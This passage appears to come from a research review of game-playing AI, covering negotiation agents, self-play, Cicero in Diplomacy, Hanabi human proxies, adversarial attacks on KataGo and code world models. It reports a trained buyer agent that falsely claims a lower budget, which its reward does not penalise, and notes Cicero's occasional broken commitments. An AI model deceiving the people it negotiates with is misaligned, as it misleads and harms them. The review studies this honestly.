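The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced before. Its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, although it reached a deal in only 75% of the talks. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The buyer reportedly captured 41% of the saving when there was a deal, but since a quarter of the talks earned nothing, its average reward would then be about 0.31, still well above 0.18.

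The skill carried over to new products and to sellers told to beg, insult or refuse to budge, but all of these were the same kind of negotiation. Liu and colleagues didn't test the buyer with people, who might find it unpleasant to negotiate with. In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. It opened at $10 and later claimed that it couldn't go above $30, and the seller accepted. The reward doesn't penalise false claims like this, and the seller has no later chance to stop believing the buyer because they negotiate only one sale, whereas two Diplomacy players may have to keep negotiating for another ten years of game time.

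### Self-play with a language model

Self-play can supply the training games when there is no separate opponent to learn from. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, had a model with 7 billion parameters play 1,000 games against itself in each of six games, including Connect Four and liar's dice. They then estimated how good each move was from the games in which it appeared:

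$$r(s,a) = \frac{N_{\text{win}}(s,a)}{N_{\text{all}}(s,a)}$$

If players made move *a* from position *s* in 20 games and won 13 of them, the move's value is 0.65. The model first learned to imitate moves with values above 0.5. A second stage of training then made good moves more likely and bad ones less likely. Unlike direct preference optimisation, this stage didn't need pairs of moves from the same position.

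The researchers also tried training the model against random players and against tree search of various strengths, but self-play worked best. Against the strongest search program, the model won only about 5% of its games, so it had few successful moves to learn from. This table shows its average win rate in the six games, with ties counted as half a win:

| Opponent | Before training | After self-play |
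|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 65% |
| Random player | 52% | 70% |
| Tree search | 6% | 11% |

The trained model overtook GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2024, but tree search during play was still much stronger. The model lost every game of Connect Four and Nim to tree search. Most of its 11% score came from Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which looking ahead matters less.

The evidence of transfer to other games was weak. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on three games it hadn't trained on, each against a random player. Its win rate rose from 88% to 92% in the dice game Pig and from 37% to 60% in the prisoner's dilemma, but fell from 71% to 67% in a blind auction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other, and a player who always betrays never scores less than the opponent. If a win meant outscoring the opponent, the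 model may have become more likely to betray, which would make it a worse partner for people.

### Learning from a search program's records

A language model can also learn from search without using it during a game. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) train small networks as search experts for four board games. The networks learn by self-play and run 50 simulations of tree search before each move. For every position, the program records the chosen move, a plausible alternative, a likely reply and the estimated values. It replays these lines of play to confirm they are legal, then turns them into a written explanation of the choice.

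The most successful way to use the explanations was to show them to a teacher and not to the student. The student sees only the position *x* and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the model, which also sees the explanation *e*, gives its own probabilities for each next word. Training reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, e, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where *q* is the teacher's distribution, *p* is the student's, and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. This is the KL divergence that piKL uses as a penalty, but here it pulls the student towards a copy that knows the result of a search, not towards human play. Because the student writes the answers, it gets guidance on its own mistakes and not just on positions handled by an expert.

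Molfetta and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 15 other board games and on mathematics. As a control, they trained another copy in the same way on the moves of a simple bot that followed fixed rules:

| Training | Wins in new games | Legal moves | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 65% | 24.1 |
| Copying the explanations | 20% | 35% | 30.3 |
| Teacher sees the simple bot's choices | 35% | 70% | 33.9 |
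| Teacher sees the search records | 45% | 75% | 36.6 |

Here the skills did transfer to unfamiliar games, and even to mathematics. But two thirds of the improvement in wins also appeared with the simple bot, so that part didn't depend on search. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that they come from few games. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 45% to 50% with either the search records or the simple bot. A larger Qwen model that reasons before answering improved from 54% to 63% with the search records, but fell to 16% when it learned to copy the explanations directly.

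This method is hard to classify as either a hybrid or a language model on its own, and so is DipLLM, which learned from a planner's choices. In both cases the search takes place before the game. The resulting agent is faster, but a developer can't strengthen it by giving a planner more time on a difficult move. The search experts learned only from self-play, so their records also lack human conventions.

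### Models that write their own planner

A language model without a separate planner can also search during the game if it can run code. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra do this in a separate test of the ARC-AGI-3 games. For each game, the model wrote its own tools, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a route. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A further program compared its predictions with what happened.

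This is close to the code world models of Lehrach and colleagues, except that GPT-6 Astra was given no written rules and was not told what to build. The results are separate from the 62.7% and 99.9% scores, and ARC Prize treats them as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Smaller models can also work this way. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winner of its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, an entry from the company Tufa Labs, as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. It reasons, runs some code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

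## What tests with people and human stand-ins show

Most of the agents that use language models or code have played only against other programs. The evidence about play with people comes mainly from Diplomacy and Hanabi. It helps answer whether an agent needs a model of human play or language to do well with people, and which part of a hybrid is responsible for its results. Cicero always used its anchor, planner and language model together in its online league, so we can't tell from its score which of them was responsible.

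### Cicero against people who expected an AI

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes 24 more games of full-press Diplomacy between Cicero and people. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats, so people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The people came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 per game. Games took about three hours, with ten minutes for each turn. Unlike the league's players, these players knew they would face an AI, but not which powers it controlled.

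A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with every power:

| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
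| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Some of these averages come from very few games. People played France 14 times but England only five. The mix of players may also have helped Cicero. Each person faced at least three copies of it, which shared the same expectations about how to cooperate. DORA did badly when it was alone among agents that played differently, and a person among several Ciceros may have had similar trouble.

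### Changing what Cicero can say

The researchers also ran 180 games without people, with copies of Cicero playing all seven powers, to see how much Cicero's language contributed. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three wrote ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only messages about moves got through. In the last 60, the researchers replaced the messages with random ones from old human games.

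The content of the messages made little difference. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The researchers take this as evidence that Cicero wins through tactics.

This doesn't show how much language helps with people. The copies all use the same anchor policy, value function and planner, so they can predict one another fairly well without talking. People can't run Cicero's planner, and they may need to hear a plan before they will help with it. The recipient clearly matters, because in Meta's simulations with agents that imitated people, Cicero scored less than half as much when it sent them no messages.

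The choice of power is also a poor basis for comparison, because France is a strong position regardless of how an agent works. The interval for the effect of language extends to 0.9 centres, and the average power holds just under five, so the test can't rule out a benefit of nearly a fifth of that average. The three copies that could talk may also have started too far apart to have much to discuss.

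### How often people followed Cicero's suggestions

The games with people give a more direct measure of persuasion. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the orders they intended to give, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans too. A program extracted the moves proposed in each message. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea, England suggested Sweden instead, and Germany went to Sweden, the researchers counted this as successful persuasion.

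People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. Their success rates differed:

| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People followed Cicero's suggestions about half as often as one another's. The figures are rough because people sent each other only 2,276 messages, which would include about 180 attempts at persuasion, and because the program that counted persuasion made mistakes. When experts checked a sample, 81% of the cases it had counted were correct, and it had found 72% of the real ones.

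People may also have ignored good suggestions because they came from an AI, so the 10.9% success rate may not depend only on how persuasive Cicero's messages were. Players guessed throughout the game which opponents were AIs. By the end, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 means finding every AI without mistaking any person for one. Even people playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

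Players also trusted Cicero less and lied to it more. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. The study's counts imply that about 5% of people's messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

Cicero may not have deserved this distrust. The detection program found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of the messages people sent each other. However, experts agreed with only 20 of the 39 broken commitments it flagged in a sample. In one case, Italy agreed to a retreat if Turkey dislodged its unit from Serbia, and the program wrongly classified this as a promise to move to Serbia. The program also can't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, which may matter more than a broken promise about a single order.

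The players themselves had mostly unfavourable opinions of the AIs. In 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, but only 17% said this of the AIs. Just over half disagreed that they had enjoyed talking with the AIs.

### What newer language models might add

Cicero's language model dates from 2022, so its success rate is a poor guide to how persuasive AI can be now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in 18,978 conversations. In most of these, a person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

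The strongest human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional canvassers did.

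It is uncertain how much of this advantage would carry over to Diplomacy. The people in these conversations weren't competing with the persuader, whereas a Diplomacy player negotiates with rivals and can soon see whether they kept their promises. The models also benefited from writing more, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A Diplomacy player with ten minutes for up to six conversations has little time to read long messages.

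What players talk about may matter as well as how well they argue. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games between people for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlation was 0.24 for discussing moves and 0.20 for building rapport.

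These correlations are weak, and they don't show that the tactics caused the gains. People who write more use more of every tactic, and a player who is doing well may have more to discuss.

Li and colleagues then gave three small language models (8 to 24 billion parameters) 1,000 situations from the human games and asked each to write the next message. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful turns made their style more human, but these two gaps remained. None of the models played the game, so it isn't clear whether a more human style would win them more help.

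### Building a stand-in for human players

Researchers can test many more agents if human proxies take the place of people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built such proxies for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the site hanab.live. They first trained networks to imitate the players. The imitators often failed in unfamiliar positions, so the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original imitator. This training minimises

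$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here τ is the imitator, π is the proxy, and the first term falls as the proxy learns to score better. The researchers set λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

The imitators lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 66% to 76% of three-player games. The finished proxies did so in fewer than 0.4%. The proxies also stayed close to human play. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen games, only a few percentage points below the imitators. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.

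Dizdarević and colleagues also tried removing the penalty. In three-player games with two proxies, an imitator averaged 18.9 points, while an agent that started from the same imitator but trained without the penalty averaged only 6.9. This supports using an anchor throughout training, but the comparison is confounded because the agent trained without the penalty had become a weak player as well as a less human one. It scored just 4.0 with its own copies.

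Dizdarević and colleagues haven't yet tested the proxies in games with people. The proxies represent players on hanab.live, who follow a published collection of conventions, so an agent that does well with the proxies might still confuse a beginner.

### The Hanabi challenge

Entrants in the challenge play 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. The organisers released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games for training. These are the average scores out of 25:

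| Agent | Human information used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | – |
| Best response to an imitator | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then penalised self-play | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | Written description | 9.9 | 14.6 |
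| DeepSeek-R1 | General training only | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Imitation | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response, for comparison | Full data set | 22.6 | 18.8 |

The best two-player entrant, off-belief learning, used no human games. It trains a series of agents. The first treats a hint only as the information it gives about the cards. Each later agent learns to play with a partner at the level below, and the table lists the fourth. The method suits Hanabi because the rules require hints to be true, which gives every player the same starting point. It has a weaker starting point in Diplomacy, where a promise may be false, and on the narrow road, where the rules favour neither left nor right.

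A good training method helped more than a small number of human games. Penalised self-play did poorly in two-player games because it was anchored to an imitator that scored only 2.1 with the proxies. With the full data set, a best response to an imitator scored 22.6, slightly above off-belief learning. But the proxies had learned from the same data, which probably favoured the best response.

A description of the players' conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's two-player score from 5.4 to 9.9, but the language model still scored zero in at least half of those games. In three-player games, it had the highest score of any agent without the full data set, although off-belief learning wasn't tested there. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model and played only 100 games, so these scores don't show how well a current language model would coordinate.

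### Hanabi with real partners

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports a test with 56 people. Each played one game with an expert human partner, one with piKL3, and one with an ordinary best response to an imitator. Both agents had learned from about 235,000 human games. The players didn't know who their partner was.

| Players | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
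|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the two agents performed about equally well. Experts did best with other experts, probably because they knew the same conventions. The agents' training data came from a different site with fewer experts, so it included less expert play.

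The researchers then had experts play repeatedly with both agents. The experts averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the best response. They scored perfectly in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in average scores about 10% of the time, and in perfect scores about 6% of the time. piKL3 is probably the better partner for experts, but the evidence is modest.

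Even a clear win wouldn't have shown which part of piKL3 was responsible. It differs from the best response in three ways: it trains with a better model of human partners, is penalized for deviating from human play, and searches during the game. The researchers couldn't run enough games to test these differences separately.

### The partners people prefer

People may dislike an agent even when they score well with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The teams' scores didn't differ significantly. But when people compared the two agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which they trusted more and which they understood better, but not on the question about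 mental workload.

Experienced players were especially critical of the other-play agent. Three people reached 24 points with it, one short of a perfect score, but all three strongly preferred SmartBot. Some people found it undemanding to play with the other-play agent only because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated, although they had never seen a human game, so SmartBot's advantage didn't come simply from having human-written rules. The study left out agents that imitate people because their developers hadn't released them, so it doesn't show whether people would have liked an agent anchored to human play even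 more.

Team scores predicted these ratings poorly. With an agent that moved at random excluded, the correlation between the team's score and the person's rating was 0.20, so team scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other AIs didn't significantly predict its ratings.

Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Players could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know the card was unplayable. Avoiding moves that look foolish could therefore make an agent more popular, even if this hardly changed its score.

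Popularity could matter more in Diplomacy than in Hanabi, because a Diplomacy player can attack a frustrating partner or find another ally, while a Hanabi player has to finish the game with them. A test that measures only the result of a short game would miss some of this effect.

### An experiment that would separate the parts

To find out what the anchor, search and language each contribute, researchers would have to remove them separately while people are playing. For Cicero, this would take eight versions, covering every combination of three choices:

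- The agent uses an anchor policy learned from people or a policy learned by self-play alone.
- It searches before choosing its orders or plays directly from its policy.
- It exchanges messages or stays silent.

Each game would have one version of Cicero and six people, who would know that an AI was playing but not which power it controlled. The versions would rotate through all seven powers. After each game, players would also say whom they would ally with again.

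Comparing the four versions that have a component with the four that lack it would show how much it adds on average. The combinations would also show whether the components depend on each other, as they probably do. For example, Cicero's anchor policy uses messages to predict what people will do, so a version without this policy could send messages but would struggle to learn from the replies. Another version could send messages but ignore the replies, to measure how much sending messages helps without reading them.

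This experiment would need about 1,000 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point contribution, assuming scores vary as much as they did in Diplodocus's tournament. The standard error there was 4 points after 50 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for single-game scores. Cicero's league had 40 games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* planned five to ten games between people and a version of Cicero restricted to messages about moves, but so few games could reveal only a very large effect.

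Hanabi would be an easier place to start. Researchers could remove piKL3's components one at a time, use human proxies to find the most informative comparisons, then repeat those with people. This could separate the anchor's effect from that of search, but measuring the value of conversation would still require a game where players can talk.

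## Which approach copes with rare situations

An agent can do well in ordinary games with people and still fail in a rare position, under a rare rule or with an unusual partner. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that test one approach at a time, in different games, so it shows how each approach fails more clearly than which one is best.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play should cope best with unusual positions in two-player zero-sum games like Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and is superhuman in ordinary games.

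*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

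The attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo misevaluates the danger to those stones, a mistake that even a novice can learn to avoid.

KataGo's developer gives a likely reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the attacks. In Go, large groups can race to capture each other in a vast number of situations. Self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns about other groups doesn't carry over to them. An adversary needs to find only one of the many kinds of ring that KataGo misjudges.

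Self-play can also teach the wrong lesson about positions it does reach. If a player wins from a lost position because its opponent, a copy of itself, fails to take advantage, the value network learns from that game that the position was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looks for such cases by comparing self-play results with the true values of positions, and concludes that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play.

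### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting a Go program. KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them, starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat them.

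The second defence was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo usually overcame the attacks it had trained against but remained vulnerable to new ones. The table includes a result from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move.

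| Version of KataGo | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

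More search stopped some attacks but not others. The attacks also took much less computation than the defences. The gift attack took 6% as much as training the network it beat, and the separately trained ring attack took less than 5%.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small patches. Ring attacks beat this program too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an agent that plays only against opponents that evaluate positions as it does may never face play that exposes its errors in judging groups.

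It isn't clear whether the latest versions of KataGo have the same weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks released in March and April 2026, but the update log lists no new test against these attacks.

Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 doesn't settle the question, because he was protecting a lead rather than steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. Shin, the top-ranked player in the world, won by two games to one, as Kang (2026) reports in *Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock*. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* article *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026). In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less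 room to catch up.

### A rule that almost never matters

The gift attack exploits a rare rule in Go that prevents endless loops by forbidding moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and the rule then stops it from capturing one back. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

KataGo's network receives information about this rule, including which moves it currently forbids. But as the developer explains in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the version of the rule. The version makes no difference in well over 99% of positions, and similar shapes are usually harmless in ordinary games, so self-play provides very few examples of the exception. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for extra search to correct than the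 misjudged rings.

Unusual partners cause a similar problem in cooperative games, as with the agent that spoiled its partner's tomato soup. Designers can add odd partners, layouts or positions to the training games, but this prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation they thought to include.

### How good an uncommon move has to be

Anchored planning can miss a good move because people seldom play it. Under piKL, the probability of an action is proportional to τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where τ is the human anchor policy, *Q* is the expected score and λ is the anchor strength. A rare action therefore becomes more likely than a common one when

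$$\tau_{\text{rare}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{rare}}}{\lambda}\right) > \tau_{\text{common}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{common}}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the advantage in expected score that it needs:

$$Q_{\text{rare}} - Q_{\text{common}} > \lambda \ln\frac{\tau_{\text{common}}}{\tau_{\text{rare}}}$$

Suppose people choose the common action half the time and the rare one once in a million times. The ratio is 500,000 and its logarithm is 13.1, so the rare action has to be worth 13.1λ more. This table gives the required advantage in percentage points of the score for one game:

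| How often people choose the rare action | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.003 (Cicero) | λ = 0.0001 (Diplodocus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 39 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Once in 10,000 | 85 | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Once in a million | 131 | 3.9 | 0.13 |

At λ = 0.1, the one-in-a-million action needs an advantage of 1.31. A whole game is worth less than that, so a planner with this setting would prefer the common action even if it lost the game and the rare one won it. Cicero's setting requires an advantage of 0.039, and the one Bakhtin and colleagues used for Diplodocus's own moves requires only 0.0013. The penalty therefore does little to stop either agent from playing a much better move, provided the value function rates it as much better.

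The anchor policy is also least reliable in unusual positions. If no human game resembles the position, a neural network extrapolates the anchor's probabilities, but the planner applies the same penalty as in a familiar opening. This is another reason to keep λ small for the agent's own moves.

The short list of candidate actions is a more serious obstacle, because a planner can't choose an action that isn't on it. Diplodocus compares at most 30 sets of orders per player, which it samples from its proposal network. If the network gives a set of orders a probability of one in a million, even 1,000 samples would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Cicero uses its anchor policy to select the final 35 candidates, which can eliminate a strong but unusual move before the planner evaluates it.

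### When another player does something unexpected

The same calculation shows when Diplodocus would predict a surprising move by another player. Suppose Germany has a reply that people choose once in a million times, and it is worth 5 percentage points more than the usual reply, which people choose half the time. Diplodocus assigns equal probability to Germany having a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. For Germany to favor the surprising reply, its advantage would have to exceed 0.13, 1.3, 13 or 131 points respectively. Germany would therefore almost certainly play it with either of the two lower values of λ, and almost never with the other two. Diplodocus would give the surprising reply a probability of about one half, as long as it was on Germany's short list.

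These types cover people who find an unusually good move, but not people with unusual aims. All four value the same final score, so none represents a player who wants revenge. The anchor can predict revenge only to the extent that the board and recent orders show it and people in similar positions usually took it.

Cicero's anchor policy also uses messages, which lets it respond to a wider range of behaviour but gives unusual partners another way to mislead it. Russia did this with false thanks for a convoy. When people knew they were playing an AI, they lied to Cicero more than to each other, and records of games between people can't show how people will treat a program.

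### Exact defences and honest threats

Anchored self-play should do better than imitation at valuing stalemate lines, which require exact defence. If a line must be held for ten turns, an imitator with a 95% chance of giving the right orders each turn will hold it with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A player with a 99.5% chance each turn will hold it with probability 95%. Bakhtin and colleagues credit part of Diplodocus's success to valuing such positions correctly. This is plausible, but its tournament scores combine every kind of position and don't isolate the effect.

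Cicero had trouble talking to players it intended to attack. Players often attack each other but seldom tell the victim first, so Cicero's hostile intents were sometimes unlike anything in its language model's training data, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

Meta labeled false promises with the promised orders, which probably made this worse because it left few examples of what to write when an attack is coming. Filters could catch some of the resulting bad messages but couldn't supply good ones, which may explain some of Cicero's silences before an attack.

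A language-model prior can be less restrictive than a human anchor. For instance, Schultz and colleagues' chess planner can eventually try a move that its language model undervalues. But the same model also predicts the board after each move, with 99.6% accuracy on random positions. If errors were independent, a line of 20 moves would contain at least one about 8% of the time. A program that correctly implements the rules avoids these errors in any position.

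### A program with one rule missing

Code is risky because the program may leave out a rule. Aguilar Martín tested this on a chess-like game played on a five-by-five board. Players try to capture the opponent's general, and a game that reaches 100 moves is normally a draw. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins at that point.

The new rule decides only 2.5% of random games, because most of them end before the limit. It decides a much larger share of games between planners, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one test, 27.5% of these games reached the limit, but elsewhere the paper's estimate is that the rule decides about half of them.

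To measure how much omitting the rule hurts play, Aguilar Martín wrote one program with the full rules and another with every rule but this one. A planner then used each program in games where the rule applied. With draws counting as half a win, the planner without the rule averaged 0.404 against a planner with the full rules, while a planner with the full rules averaged 0.495 against another like it. Omitting the rule therefore lowered the average score by 0.091, which is well outside the margin of error with 2,400 games for each result.

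The programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of the 20 passed every test, and planners using them averaged 0.345, probably because the programs also had other faults. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and the planners averaged 0.471. The programs without the rule were right in at least 98% of the positions that a planner visited, but the few they got wrong were the ones that decided games, so overall accuracy was almost no use for detecting the problem.

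### The chance that testing misses a rule

Aguilar Martín derives a formula for this risk. If a random game triggers the rule with probability *r*, then *N* independent test games all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. The expected loss from an omitted rule is this probability multiplied by its cost in play:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, the formula gives these results:

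| Random test games | Chance that every game misses the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The first row matters because Lehrach and colleagues tested their code world models on only five random games, which would usually fail to reveal that a program had omitted a rule this rare. They gave the language model the written rules, which made such an omission less likely. For a rule that decides one random game in 10,000, a developer would need about 46,000 random games to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

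Aguilar Martín measured how much the fault hurt play in this game and also proved a limit that applies more generally. If a planner plays the same game twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct program and once with the faulty one, the two games are identical until the search uses the faulty part. The fault therefore can't reduce the win rate by more than the probability that the search ever uses that part.

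The formula also assumes that the language model corrects the program once a test reveals the mistake. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, this assumption failed.

### Why examples didn't repair the program

Aguilar Martín tried to teach the missing rule by adding examples of it. In one attempt, the flawed program's planner played games, the correct program labelled the results, and the language model received more of these examples in each of three rounds. Other attempts used positions built to show the rule or positions collected from real games. A win rate of about 50% would mean the repair had worked.

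| Information about the missing rule | GPT-5.4-mini wrote the rule | Win rate with GPT-5.4-mini | Win rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 28% | – |
| Up to 11 examples from planners' games | No | 28–42% | – |
| 120 constructed examples | No | 35% | 5% |
| 54 real examples | No | 35% | 42% |
| The written rule and 120 constructed examples | Yes | 53% | – |

GPT-5.4 didn't write the rule from examples either. Its program failed when it tried to fit the constructed positions, which could never arise in a real game, and predicted only 0.4% of the test moves correctly. Each win rate comes from one program and 30 or 40 games, so the differences between the failed attempts mean little. It matters more that one written sentence produced the rule when no set of examples did.

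A larger experiment had the same result. The two models wrote 120 programs in total, from up to 200 random games at a time, and all of them omitted the rule. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had been cutting off the correct results. With complete error messages, all 12 new programs still omitted the rule, although nine got almost everything else right.

The finding may not apply to the newest models. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026. The checks on other companies' models covered only three programs by Qwen3-Coder and two trials with Claude Sonnet, all without the rule. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unwritten rules of ARC-AGI-3 games and written programs that simulate them. However, it could choose its own experiments in those games, while Aguilar Martín's models had to learn from the records they received.

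### Testing the program with skilled play

A better test uses games between competent players, because these games reach the positions that matter to a planner. Aguilar Martín demonstrates this with Beacon, a game invented for the purpose. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight correct moves to survive. These moves reveal the type to an opponent who understands the game. Players who survive then guess each other's type, and the better guesser wins.

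A random player has a one-in-two chance of surviving each move, so both players reach the end in only one random game out of 65,536. Aguilar Martín wrote a program whose only mistake was to reverse the opponent's type in the final round. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games against a correct program. When one of the 2,000 random games was replaced with a competently played one, the test found four errors and rejected the program.

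This test requires a correct version of the game and a planner good enough to reach the critical positions, and an agent facing a new game may have neither. The test also only detects the mistake, so a person may still have to find the missing rule and write it down.

Aguilar Martín built both games to expose the problem, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. Small games with complete rules showed almost no sign of it. Among five possible extra rules for Connect Four, none was both rare in random play and important in skilled play, since whatever a planner can force also tends to happen by chance. But Go's ban on repeated positions seems to be a natural example. It almost never affects the result unless an opponent deliberately brings it into play, in which case it can decide the game.

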